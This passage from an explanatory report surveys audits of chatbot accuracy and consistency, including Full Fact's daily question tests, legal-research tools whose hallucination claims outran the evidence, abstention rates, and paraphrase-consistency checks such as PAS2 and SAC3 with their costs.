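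The British fact-checking charity Full Fact also measured consistency. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. Full Fact counts a chatbot as consistent only if it gives materially the same answer over time and "when asked in different ways". It calls the results mixed. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions, but some presented old information as current.

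*Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, gives several examples of chatbot errors. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, some chatbots correctly answered 2025, the year the women's team won the European Championship, on some days but answered 2022 on others. A consistency test could flag that error. Several also said the weekly payment for asylum seekers was £8.86, which the government had replaced with £9.95 in June 2025. A paraphrase test will pass a chatbot that gives the old figure for every wording of the question. A model that answers faithfully from an old government page would make the same mistake and cite the page correctly.

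### What developers say

Legal technology companies made much stronger claims than the audit supported. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues found that the companies had published no clear evidence for these claims.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The LexisNexis claim may be true in the narrow sense that its links lead to real documents, but Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* for every question would also meet that standard. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the audit and said it was promising sound links, not perfection. The audit's figures don't cover that version.

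Companies can also keep outsiders from testing a product. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool and granted it only after the researchers published their first results.

Developers sometimes argue that an audit tested something other than the product people use. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because IFPG ran part of its test through an API, which lets software send questions directly to the model. IFPG replied that its internal study comparing the API with the web version had found similar results. Microsoft said that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections but gave no error rate.

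Developers' own tests and field audits can also differ on how often models abstain. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of SimpleQA questions, while the news assistants refused 0.5% of the questions in the EBU and BBC audit. These figures don't contradict each other, because the models and questions differed and the news assistants could search the web. But they show that a high abstention rate on a test of obscure facts is poor evidence of how often a product will decline to answer in ordinary use.

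### From research code to products

Lawyers and news readers already use products that retrieve documents and cite them. At least one commercial model, Cohere's Command R+, has been fine-tuned to give evidence-supported answers. The companies that make the legal products publish few technical details, so it isn't clear whether their tools use such training.

*PAS2* is a public demonstration of paraphrase-consistency testing. It sends the user's question and several rewordings to a randomly chosen model, and a randomly chosen judge model then checks the answers for factual conflicts.

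The *PAS2* website ranks pairs of answering and judging models by user feedback, but it has only 23 ratings. No pair has more than three, and several have a perfect score from a single rating. Users agreed with the judge in 21 of the 23 cases. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a user who doesn't already know the right answer can't recognise an error that the model repeats each time the question is rephrased. The demonstration shows that the test is easy to build with current models, but not that it works reliably in a product.

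A developer can add a paraphrase test without training data or curated documents, even to a model available only through an API. However, every question then requires extra calls to the model, ten in the case of SAC3 with three rewordings. The user either waits for the result or sees the answer before the test has finished.

Most of the work of fine-tuning happens before anyone uses the model. Ground-GRPO, for example, used about 3,300 training questions. Once the search is complete, the fine-tuned model can answer in a single call.

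Curated documents can be a much larger expense. Thomson Reuters says that more than 650 lawyers write and edit the collection of over 90,000 items behind Ask Practical Law AI. Magesh and colleagues blame the limits of that collection for the tool's many incomplete responses. Such collections also need continual updating because laws and benefit rates change.

The extra calls are most useful when a product is often wrong. If a paraphrase test catches 60% of wrong answers and flags 10% of right ones, about half of its warnings on IFPG's questions about how to vote would be correct. That share would be three quarters for a chatbot that gets one in three of those questions wrong.
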